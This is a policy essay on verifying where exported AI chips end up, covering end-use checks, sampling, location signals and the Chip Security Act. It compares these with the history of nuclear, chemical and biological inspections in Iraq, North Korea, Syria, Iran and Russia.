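The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That was up from just over 1,400 in 60 countries the year before, according to the text of a bill on congress.wiki. The checks covered every kind of goods that BIS controls, so only some were of AI chips. Only 54 took place before BIS had decided on a licence. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 560 applications.

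The inspector general calculated that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items the United States exports each year. BIS replied that most American exports are outside its authority or harmless, like farm goods. That objection is fair, but it does not show that BIS checks enough of the dangerous goods.

The number of sites matters more than the number of chips, because an officer can see thousands of servers in one visit. Comparing checks with chips is therefore misleading too, though it produces an even more alarming ratio. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the licensing policy of January 2026 would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million Nvidia H200 chips. Those alone would fill about 125,000 servers with eight chips each.

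The number of sites is more manageable. Officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of the checks in 2025, or roughly 1,620. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 such officers that June, which works out to about 135 checks each for the year. At that pace, one officer could visit all 117 of Malaysia's data-centre projects in a year. However, a thorough count at a large data centre takes longer than an ordinary check, and chips may be at greater risk with distributors and small firms, which are harder to track.

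BIS has been adding officers. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the agency, Kessler (2026) said it had 25 officers abroad and asked for money to raise that to 65. At 135 checks each, 65 officers could make nearly 8,800 a year. The new posts would make the most difference in Southeast Asia. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* notes that when BIS had officers in only nine places, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

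Kessler also said his enforcement staff already had more cases and leads than they could handle. More visits would add to the backlog unless BIS hired more investigators. His request would raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of posts from 299 to 669.

### The Megaspeed case

BIS used an end-use check in its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based data-centre company. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official account. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then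 took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not disclose the findings of the visit.

The news article *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) cites an unnamed senior Indonesian official who said police had searched the company's local arm in early 2026 at the FBI's request. They reportedly found server racks, apparently still packed, but no AI chips. The official said that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone on to China. The Indonesian police declined to comment. Another article published a day later, *Mabes Polri-FBI Geledah Kantor Megaspeed di Jakarta, dalami Dugaan Penyelundupan Chip Nvidia* (Yunizar, 2026), described the search as a joint one by the national police and the FBI.

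In November 2026 news organisations alleged that Megaspeed had passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections, according to Ang. It called its business "legitimate and lawful" (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Singapore's police had looked into suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

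The empty racks suggest that chips went to China, but do not prove it. Megaspeed's Indonesian arm works out of another firm's office in Jakarta and rents space in an industrial estate 45 km away. Soeriaatmadja does not make clear which site held the racks. Chips missing from one address might be at another. To rule that out, investigators would need a list of every site where the company had declared chips, and would have to visit them all at about the same time.

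The June 2025 visit had the same limitation, because officials in Singapore could question managers and read records but could not count chips in Indonesia. The visit came at least five months, and perhaps more than a year, after the investigation began. For most of that time, Nvidia had not put the company on its "no sell" list.

If the $7.5 billion figure is roughly right, electricity bills would have been a simpler check. The servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026 were worth about $400,000 each. At that price, $7.5 billion buys more than 18,000 servers, which would draw at least 180 megawatts when running, or about an eighth of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. The bills would have shown fairly quickly whether Megaspeed was running close to that many.

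### How many servers to examine

Suppose an officer enters a data centre that has declared 10,000 servers. The sampling formula that IAEA inspectors use for fuel assemblies gives the number to check. If 100 servers are missing, the officer needs to check about 295 at random for a 95 percent chance of noticing that any are missing. If only 10 are missing, the number rises to about 2,590.

At five minutes a server, 295 checks would take one officer about three working days, and 2,590 would take more than five weeks. In half a day the officer could check only about 48 servers, which gives a 38 percent chance of noticing a loss if 100 servers are gone and a 5 percent chance if 10 are gone. The Chinese ministry's time limits would therefore have mattered at a site of this size.

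BIS would have to decide how large a loss matters. The IAEA has its significant quantity, but no government has set an equivalent for chips. BIS could use the November 2026 rule's threshold of about 760 H100s' worth of computing, or 95 eight-chip servers, which is close to the easier of the two cases above. A diversion of ten servers, or 80 chips, is much less serious for national security. But a smuggler could take ten servers from each of many sites, and BIS would then have to examine samples at every site to have a good chance of finding the loss.

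The officer has to choose the sample, because a sample chosen by the operator is very weak evidence. The officer should also confirm the identity of the chips inside, since a server's casing does not prove which chips the server contains.

### Locating a chip from the speed of its reply

Advanced chips can confirm their identity electronically, so a company could in principle test all 10,000 servers without a visit. Delay-based location verification also measures distance. A "landmark" server at a trusted address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its unique secret key and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay shows how far away it could be.

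Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. They have to travel there and back, so a reply that takes t milliseconds sets this limit:

maximum distance = 200 km × t ÷ 2

A signal cannot travel faster than the fibre allows, so a reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark server. The chip may be much nearer, because indirect cable routes and equipment add delay.

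A landmark server in Singapore could show that a chip is not in China by timing its replies. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from China or from a data centre in Johor with a poor connection. The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it cannot prove that a chip has gone to China.

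Location is harder to verify near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, which corresponds to 1.4 milliseconds of delay. Each further millisecond that the chip or the network takes adds 100 km to the possible distance, so confirming that a chip is in Hanoi would require a nearby landmark and a very quick reply. Tang and Tran describe the accuracy of early prototypes as a few hundred miles. Loosening the limit enough to avoid flagging many compliant chips near a border would mean missing some that had crossed it.

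Even a rough test could help BIS decide where to send its officers. Suppose smugglers have diverted 2,000 of a million chips, all 2,000 stop replying, and 1 percent of the other chips also fail to reply because of repairs or network faults. About 12,000 chips would then not be replying, and one in six of them would have been diverted, compared with one in 500 of the whole million. Officials could narrow the search further by looking for customers whose chips all stopped replying in the same week.

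### Objections and replies

Some operators worry that location checks would compromise their privacy. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that a check reveals only the broad area where a chip is, not what it is doing. That is largely convincing, but regular replies from every chip would still show how many chips a company has and when it switches them off. Competitors and foreign governments would like to know this, so the rules should limit who sees the records.

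The security objection is more emotional. Nvidia's version is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms. The fear has some basis. Reuters reported that when Representative Bill Foster first described his plans for a bill, he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. A location check doesn't need that power, but foreign customers may worry that Washington will someday ask for it. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in one of its chips.

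Determined opponents could also try to defeat the check. Taking a chip offline is easy but draws attention. According to rebuilding.tech, faking the locations of thousands of chips would be very difficult, and perhaps only a state with physical access to the chips could do it. China is such a state, so BIS should not treat a correct-looking location as proof when the chips are valuable enough to justify the effort of faking it. The proposal advises against relying on these mechanisms for exports to China or Russia.

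It is less clear how many existing chips could take part. Foster and independent experts told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and rebuilding.tech says the same of advanced chips in general. If so, a software update could be enough. But Tang and Tran report that Nvidia's own location software appears to work only on its newer Blackwell chips. Buyers already own very large numbers of H100s and H200s, which are from the previous generation. A rule for new exports would leave those chips out unless Nvidia extended its software.

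### What Nvidia has built

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The software cannot disable a chip. Its use is voluntary, and a smuggler has no reason to run it unless a licence or sales contract requires it.

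The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

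The association's words "new" and "untested" are easier to defend than "infeasible". No government has published results from a field trial. The closest equivalent may be at Alphabet, Google's parent company, which reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). That suggests the method can work on a large scale, but Alphabet controls the buildings and the network, and it is mainly trying to catch thieves. A government would need to know how well the method works when the data centre's owner is trying to deceive it. BIS could find out fairly cheaply by paying a cooperative data centre to attempt the deception.

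### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, 2025). Huizenga drafted it as an addition to that year's defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but it did not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, according to Rehman's critique, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

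The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced chip that goes abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. The Secretary could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of a device inside the chip. Newsroom America lists company attestations as another option and location signals as the toughest. The effect of the law would depend heavily on the Secretary's choice, since an attestation would only add to the many company declarations BIS already has.

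The reporting provision may be the most useful, because BIS would be told about chips whose locations can't be confirmed instead of having to look for them. Within a year, Commerce would have to require companies to report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, or when there was evidence of tampering. Companies would first get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

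Rehman, who says she has no legal background, criticizes the bill's audits and its deadlines, and both criticisms seem right. "Periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could have time to prepare. The deadlines are also long. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms. Commerce would now have two years to assess more advanced ones and up to two more to require them, though it would not have to require them at all. If the bill became law in December 2026, the advanced mechanisms could arrive as late as the end of 2030. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but would not require it to.

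In November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support made passage more likely, but the act was not yet law in early December.

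### Visits, video and signals compared

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) adds a third method to visits and location signals. An inspector can direct someone at the data centre to walk through it with a camera.

| Method | Cost | What it can prove | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | Highest, because it needs staff and travel | Particular chips were in the building that day, and the building had the power to run them | Chips can move the day after; the host can refuse or delay |
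| Video inspection | Lower, because nobody travels | Chips appeared to be in the building during the call | Easier to stage than a visit, and AI can produce fake video |
| Location signal | Low for each chip once the system exists | A working chip is within a certain distance of a landmark, as often as anyone asks | No information about chips in transit, in a warehouse or switched off, or about who is using them |

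Visits are expensive for BIS but cost little compared with the value of the goods. Mondaq reports that BIS wants $151.9 million to hire 290 agents and increase its overseas officers from 25 to more than 65. That is about $460,000 for each new person, or roughly $2,000 per working day. At that rate, examining 295 servers over three days would cost about $6,000 plus travel, at a site whose 10,000 servers might be worth $4 billion. Exporters or buyers could easily pay this as a condition of the licence. Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit independent auditors for some of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet. BIS would have to choose or rotate the auditors itself. Otherwise, they would have a reason to please the companies that paid them.

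Avellar also recommends combining the methods, with location signals running all the time and a video call or visit when something looks wrong. This would suit a country like Malaysia, where the main question is whether the chips are still there. BIS could make the signals a condition of the licences it now requires for advanced chips in Southeast Asia, without waiting for Congress.

The same arrangement would be much less useful for checking the H200s that the United States now allows into China. A signal from a data centre near Shanghai would confirm that the chips were in China, but not whether they were at an approved internet company or a military laboratory in the same city. To find out, BIS would need to visit, which still requires the Chinese government's permission.

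## Finding undeclared sites and answering a refusal of access

A government that controls access can decide which buildings inspectors see. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year during the 1980s, but they had no routine right to enter the buildings where Iraq was secretly working on enrichment.

### What inspectors found in Iraq after the war

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere as a condition of the ceasefire. The inspectors learned that Iraq had tried several ways of enriching uranium and had put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, a bulky method that the United States used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned. Inspectors had never visited the largest plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, because it held no declared material.

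Iraq obstructed inspectors in 1991 even though it had been defeated and had no legal right to refuse them access. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a base near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September, Iraq held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not hand back documents about the weapons programme. The inspectors succeeded partly because they had the right to go anywhere, but they knew where to go largely because of American intelligence.

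They also learned that the declared fuel had been at risk. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and build one bomb. Inspectors correctly found all the fuel in place that November because Iraq had not yet started to process it, but their count could not show that Iraq planned to do so before the next inspection. Allied bombing stopped the plan in January.

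### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1992 the IAEA's board used the agency's existing powers to require earlier design information for new plants, and reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. Wider routine access needed each state's consent, so in May 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol for states to sign.

| New power | What it gives inspectors | Main limit |
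|---|---|---|
| Wider declarations | Reports on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of listed equipment and every building on a nuclear site | A state can leave a secret building out |
| Short-notice access | Entry within 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting | They may not use it "mechanistically or systematically", and must normally ask the state for an explanation first |
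| Access to undeclared places | Sampling at any location the agency names | A state that says it cannot provide access need only make "every reasonable effort" to offer an alternative |
| Environmental samples | Swabs that can pick up microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium years later | They have to know where to swab; sampling across wide areas needs separate approval from the board |

States can also insist on managed access, which lets them protect commercial and other sensitive information during a visit, for example by covering equipment. The protocol covers weapon design less well, because a team that tests explosives for a bomb without using nuclear material may be doing nothing the state has to declare.

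The protocol would have helped most at Tuwaitha, where inspectors could have entered the other buildings on two hours' notice. It would have helped less at Tarmiya, unless somebody had told the agency to look there.

The 24-hour rule also depends on the state's willingness to follow it. In January 2020 the IAEA asked Iran, which was then applying the protocol provisionally, for access to two undeclared places. Crisis Group records that the two sides agreed on access only on 26 August, about seven months later, and that inspectors then visited one site and took samples. The visit to the second was due in September. Despite the delay, the samples contained traces of uranium. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. The IAEA says that until Iran resumes, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

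### North Korea and the special inspection of 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex to check this claim.

Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, and about 13.5 percent after three. The samples pointed to at least three separations between 1989 and 1991, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent waste stores, one of which North Korea had tried to disguise.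 Waste from those stores could have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium was missing from the declaration.

On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both places. A comprehensive safeguards agreement allows this when the information a state has provided, including its explanations, is not enough for the agency to do its job. The state normally has to agree to any access beyond the declared sites, but the board can call on the state to comply without delay if the matter is urgent. The IAEA had used the power only once before, in Romania, at the new government's invitation.

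North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The board gave it a month. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the board reported the country to the Security Council. In May the Council passed a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider and imposed no penalty.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors away from both sites. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors record where each fuel rod had been, which eliminated another way to work out how much plutonium it had made. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor. The deal put off the special inspection until foreign contractors had built a large part of two replacement reactors,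 which they never did.

The bargain was defensible because for eight years the freeze kept North Korea from separating the plutonium in the unloaded fuel. But the special inspection never took place. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Syria after 2007

Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. The United States had intelligence that it was a nuclear reactor, but waited until April 2008 to brief the IAEA. The agency asked for access and Syria allowed one visit, in June. By then the government had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building, but samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Bashar al-Assad's government maintained that the site was a conventional military base, according to The Jerusalem Post. Syria blamed Israel's munitions for the uranium, refused any return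 visit and kept inspectors out of three other sites that the agency thought were connected.

Syria had no Additional Protocol, so the agency could not demand short-notice access. It could have requested a special inspection, but it kept asking for voluntary cooperation. North Korea's example probably discouraged it, since a second refusal without consequences would have made special inspections look useless. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed action, and the Council took none.

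In 2024, the agency took samples at the three other sites. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that one of them had a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel. Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, gave inspectors unrestricted access in 2025.

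By August 2026 the agency was excavating the bombed site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Inspectors also visited a second location that the Syrian authorities had disclosed to them. They found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 tons of it in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026) reports that the former government had also failed to declare a fuel fabrication plant. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons, according to Zappei and Colborne's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

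The confirmation came 18 years after the agency first asked for access. Israel had already destroyed the reactor, so the delay did not give Syria a bomb. But more than seven significant quantities of natural uranium stayed outside safeguards during a civil war in which the government lost control of much of the country. There were roughly enough fuel rods to fill a reactor the size of the one at Yongbyon, which supports the long-standing allegation that North Korea helped with the project.

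### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by not explaining uranium traces at several undeclared sites, which the agency had been investigating since 2019. That same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but they cancelled the visit when Israel attacked Iran that day. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

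The agency did not need a special inspection to go back, because its ordinary powers already covered the bombed plants. The safeguards agreement required Iran to report "without delay" on the damaged plants and their material, and to let inspectors verify the report. Instead, Iran passed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation. The law lets its Supreme National Security Council withhold inspections until certain security conditions are met, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

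On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The agency then notified Iran of inspections at undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, but at first Iran admitted inspectors to only one of them, a research reactor in Tehran. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that inspectors later visited three more facilities in Tehran and the Bushehr power station, but none of the bombed sites. On 20 November the board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

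In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. It asked to inspect the tunnels as soon as possible, and Iran replied the same day without granting access. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Since then the only inspections have been at Bushehr.

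In June 2026 it briefly looked as though diplomacy might reopen the sites. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad, and Grossi said it required access for inspectors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. US Vice President JD Vance called the inspectors' return "a major milestone". A day later Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans to let inspectors examine the damaged sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026). Within weeks, by Iran's account, the United States had resumed its attacks.

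Iran still had not admitted inspectors to the bombed sites at the end of November 2026. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, was by then demanding that the IAEA condemn the strikes before asking for access (Benari, 2026, *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*).

### What the IAEA no longer knows

Iran declared the Isfahan plant, but the agency has never seen it. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor, but the agency does not know its exact location, its condition or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says the plant was "subjected to" attack, which the agency cannot check. In February 2021 the agency also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so it cannot say how many Iran could have installed at Isfahan or anywhere else.

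Inspectors have also lost continuity of knowledge over all the declared material at the bombed sites, and regaining access would not fully restore it. Suppose they return and find 90 percent of the uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent. The missing tenth would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. Bombing might have scattered it, or Iran might have moved it, and inspectors could not determine which by weighing the rest. They would have to examine damaged containers and contaminated rubble, and this evidence may get worse the longer they wait.

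The agency believes that more than 200 kg of this uranium remains at one site, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). That estimate is useful for planning, but inspectors have not verified any of this material since the attacks.

### Iran's argument and the Western reply

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), argued that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible" during a war. He cited two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that can release a state from a duty when it becomes impossible to perform or circumstances change fundamentally. He also pointed out that the agency withdrew its inspectors first and has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material.

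The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Iran has a legal duty to give access and cannot suspend it on its own. The board took the same position in a June 2026 resolution, which 21 members supported and three opposed. In November the four governments cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning, and accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

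Iran's point about danger has some basis. In March 2026 the IAEA saw new damage at the Natanz enrichment site and severe damage to a heavy-water plant that Iran said had been attacked. Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. But Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site four times that spring and still admitted inspectors there on 1 June. It has given them no access in 2026 to the ten other declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes left undamaged. On 18 February, before the new attacks, the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran. Iran could also have sent the overdue written report without putting any inspector at risk.

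The law probably does not help Iran much either. Under the Vienna Convention, a temporary impossibility can suspend a treaty only while it lasts, so Iran would still have to allow whatever is possible. The International Court of Justice rejected similar arguments in a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia, and interpreted both rules narrowly. As for the "one gram", the safeguards agreement lets the board act when inspectors cannot verify that there has been no diversion.

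Iran's better argument is that it has no solid guarantee that the United States, as a board member, would not use inspection results to choose new targets. An attacker would want to know where the surviving uranium is, and the board's November 2025 resolution asked Grossi to include locations in his reports. Confidential IAEA reports also reach journalists quickly. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes one that the news agency saw on the day it went to member states.

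The board could address that concern by asking Iran to report quantities but not locations. Iran would then have less reason to withhold its report, though it might find another. Iran has asked for a protocol on inspections under wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), but it had already abandoned the Cairo procedures, which addressed much of the same problem.

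The board's statute requires it to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it put this off five times from June 2025 to June 2026, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three, almost 15 months after finding the breach. Supporters of the delay wanted to give Iran time to cooperate, and a threat can be more useful before anyone carries it out. After two or three postponements, though, Iran had little reason to take the threat seriously. The Security Council is unlikely to do much, since Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any new measure.

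### Why nobody uses chemical challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was designed to make refusal much harder. Any party can request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, must notify that state at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.

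The voting rule also favours inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection request as frivolous or abusive only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. At the IAEA, by contrast, a majority of the board had to vote for a resolution before Iran's case went to the UN Security Council.

Yet no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, up to 2025. A government that accuses another has to show some of its evidence, which could expose an informant or a satellite's capabilities. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. The timetable makes it more likely that they will find nothing, because the host can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it inside the site. With the 12 hours' notice, the host has up to five days to remove evidence, though chemical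 traces can be hard to eliminate and inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

Governments also worry about retaliation. An accused state could demand to inspect a sensitive laboratory in the accuser's country, and managed access might not protect all the laboratory's secrets. The United States weakened its position in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An American request for an inspection would therefore raise the question of whether the United States would accept one itself.

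Less confrontational options have usually been available. After the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples collected in Britain, and the OPCW identified the chemical without an inspection in Russia. In Syria, the OPCW used special fact-finding missions and spent years questioning the government about its declaration. Those methods established that chemical attacks took place, but they did not uncover everything Assad had kept. His successors are still working with the OPCW to dispose of chemical weapons.

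The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, as some supporters say, but probably not by much, because nobody has carried one out in decades. The first government to try it will also have to defend using a procedure that every other government has avoided.

### Failing to detect and failing to act

Stronger inspection powers would have made a large difference in only some of the failures in Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran.

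| Case | Who found the evidence | Main failure | Would stronger access rights have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Inspectors, after the war | Detection | Yes at Tuwaitha; at Tarmiya only with a tip |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Inspectors' samples and American satellites | Response | Very little, because the agency already had the right to ask |
| Syria before the 2007 strike | Israeli and American intelligence | Detection by inspectors | Probably not without a tip |
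| Syria from 2008 | American intelligence and inspectors' samples | Response | Somewhat, at the three related sites |
| Iran's undeclared sites, from 2019 | Inspectors' samples | Response | They did help, by allowing the 2020 visits |
| Iran's declared uranium, since June 2025 | Nobody knows whether Iran has diverted any | Response to a refusal, which now prevents detection | No, because the agency already had access rights |

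The Syrian reactor shows that detection can also depend on governments sharing what they know. The United States and Israel had evidence of the reactor but did not give it to the IAEA before the strike, when an inspection might have settled the matter in weeks. Israel presumably feared that Syria would refuse an inspection and finish the reactor in the meantime, a fear that is hard to dismiss after what happened in North Korea.

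Better detection has limited value when the response is weak. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding a secret plant in time, and governments have a 20 percent chance of stopping it once they know, the overall chance of stopping it is 10 percent. Raising detection to 90 percent would increase that only to 18 percent, while raising the chance of an effective response to 60 percent, with detection still at 50 percent, would increase it to 30 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but in North Korea and present-day Iran the response has clearly been weaker than detection.

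The two chances are also related, because better evidence can make it easier for governments to act. The satellite photographs and plutonium samples had this effect in the case of North Korea, which the IAEA's board reported within two months. Clear access rights also help, because a refusal is then a breach that nobody has to prove with secret intelligence. This is the best argument for strengthening inspection powers even where the response has been poor.

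A weak response to a refusal can discourage inspectors and governments from using the powers they have. The IAEA has not requested a special inspection since North Korea refused one without penalty, even in Syria, where it had found uranium particles that the government would not explain.

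## Verifying biology without an inspectorate

Governments have rarely used their nuclear and chemical inspection powers, and they have none for biological weapons. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention can complain about another to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022, with allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined it in voting for an investigation, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but not a suspected weapons plant.

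### Why the books cannot balance

Nuclear accounting assumes that material which did not leave the plant is still there and that no new material has appeared. Neither assumption holds for a stock of living organisms. A bacterium that divides every half hour becomes about a million bacteria in ten hours, after 20 doublings (2^20 = 1,048,576).

Biology has no equivalent of the significant quantity used in nuclear safeguards, because a state can keep a very small stock, destroy the rest before a visit and grow more afterwards.

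Inspectors cannot verify compliance just by counting equipment, because vaccine makers, breweries and enzyme manufacturers all use fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow. Swabs from a biological site are also harder to interpret than those from a nuclear site. Particles of highly enriched uranium do not occur in nature, so they need an explanation wherever inspectors find them. Anthrax bacteria, however, live in soil, and many laboratories study them to make vaccines.

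Inspectors therefore have to judge purpose, mostly by checking whether a plant fits its owner's description of it. A vaccine factory should have sales that match its output, and an animal-feed factory should not need elaborate protection against dangerous germs. These judgements require experienced inspectors and rarely produce proof.

### The American and British visits to Russia

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organisation that was secretly developing biological weapons. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. Members of the team later recalled that dents in a steel test chamber at Obolensk, south of Moscow, looked like blast damage. Their hosts said workmen had made the dents with hammers. The visitors left convinced that they had seen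 a weapons programme, but Soviet officials went on denying it.

A Soviet delegation visited American sites in return that December. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who took part, later wrote that he had seen no sign of a weapons programme but that Moscow wanted a report saying there was one. If he was right, even a visit that went well could not reassure the Soviet government, because it had already decided what the visit would find.

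Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites first and military sites later. American and British teams saw more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including commercial drug plants.

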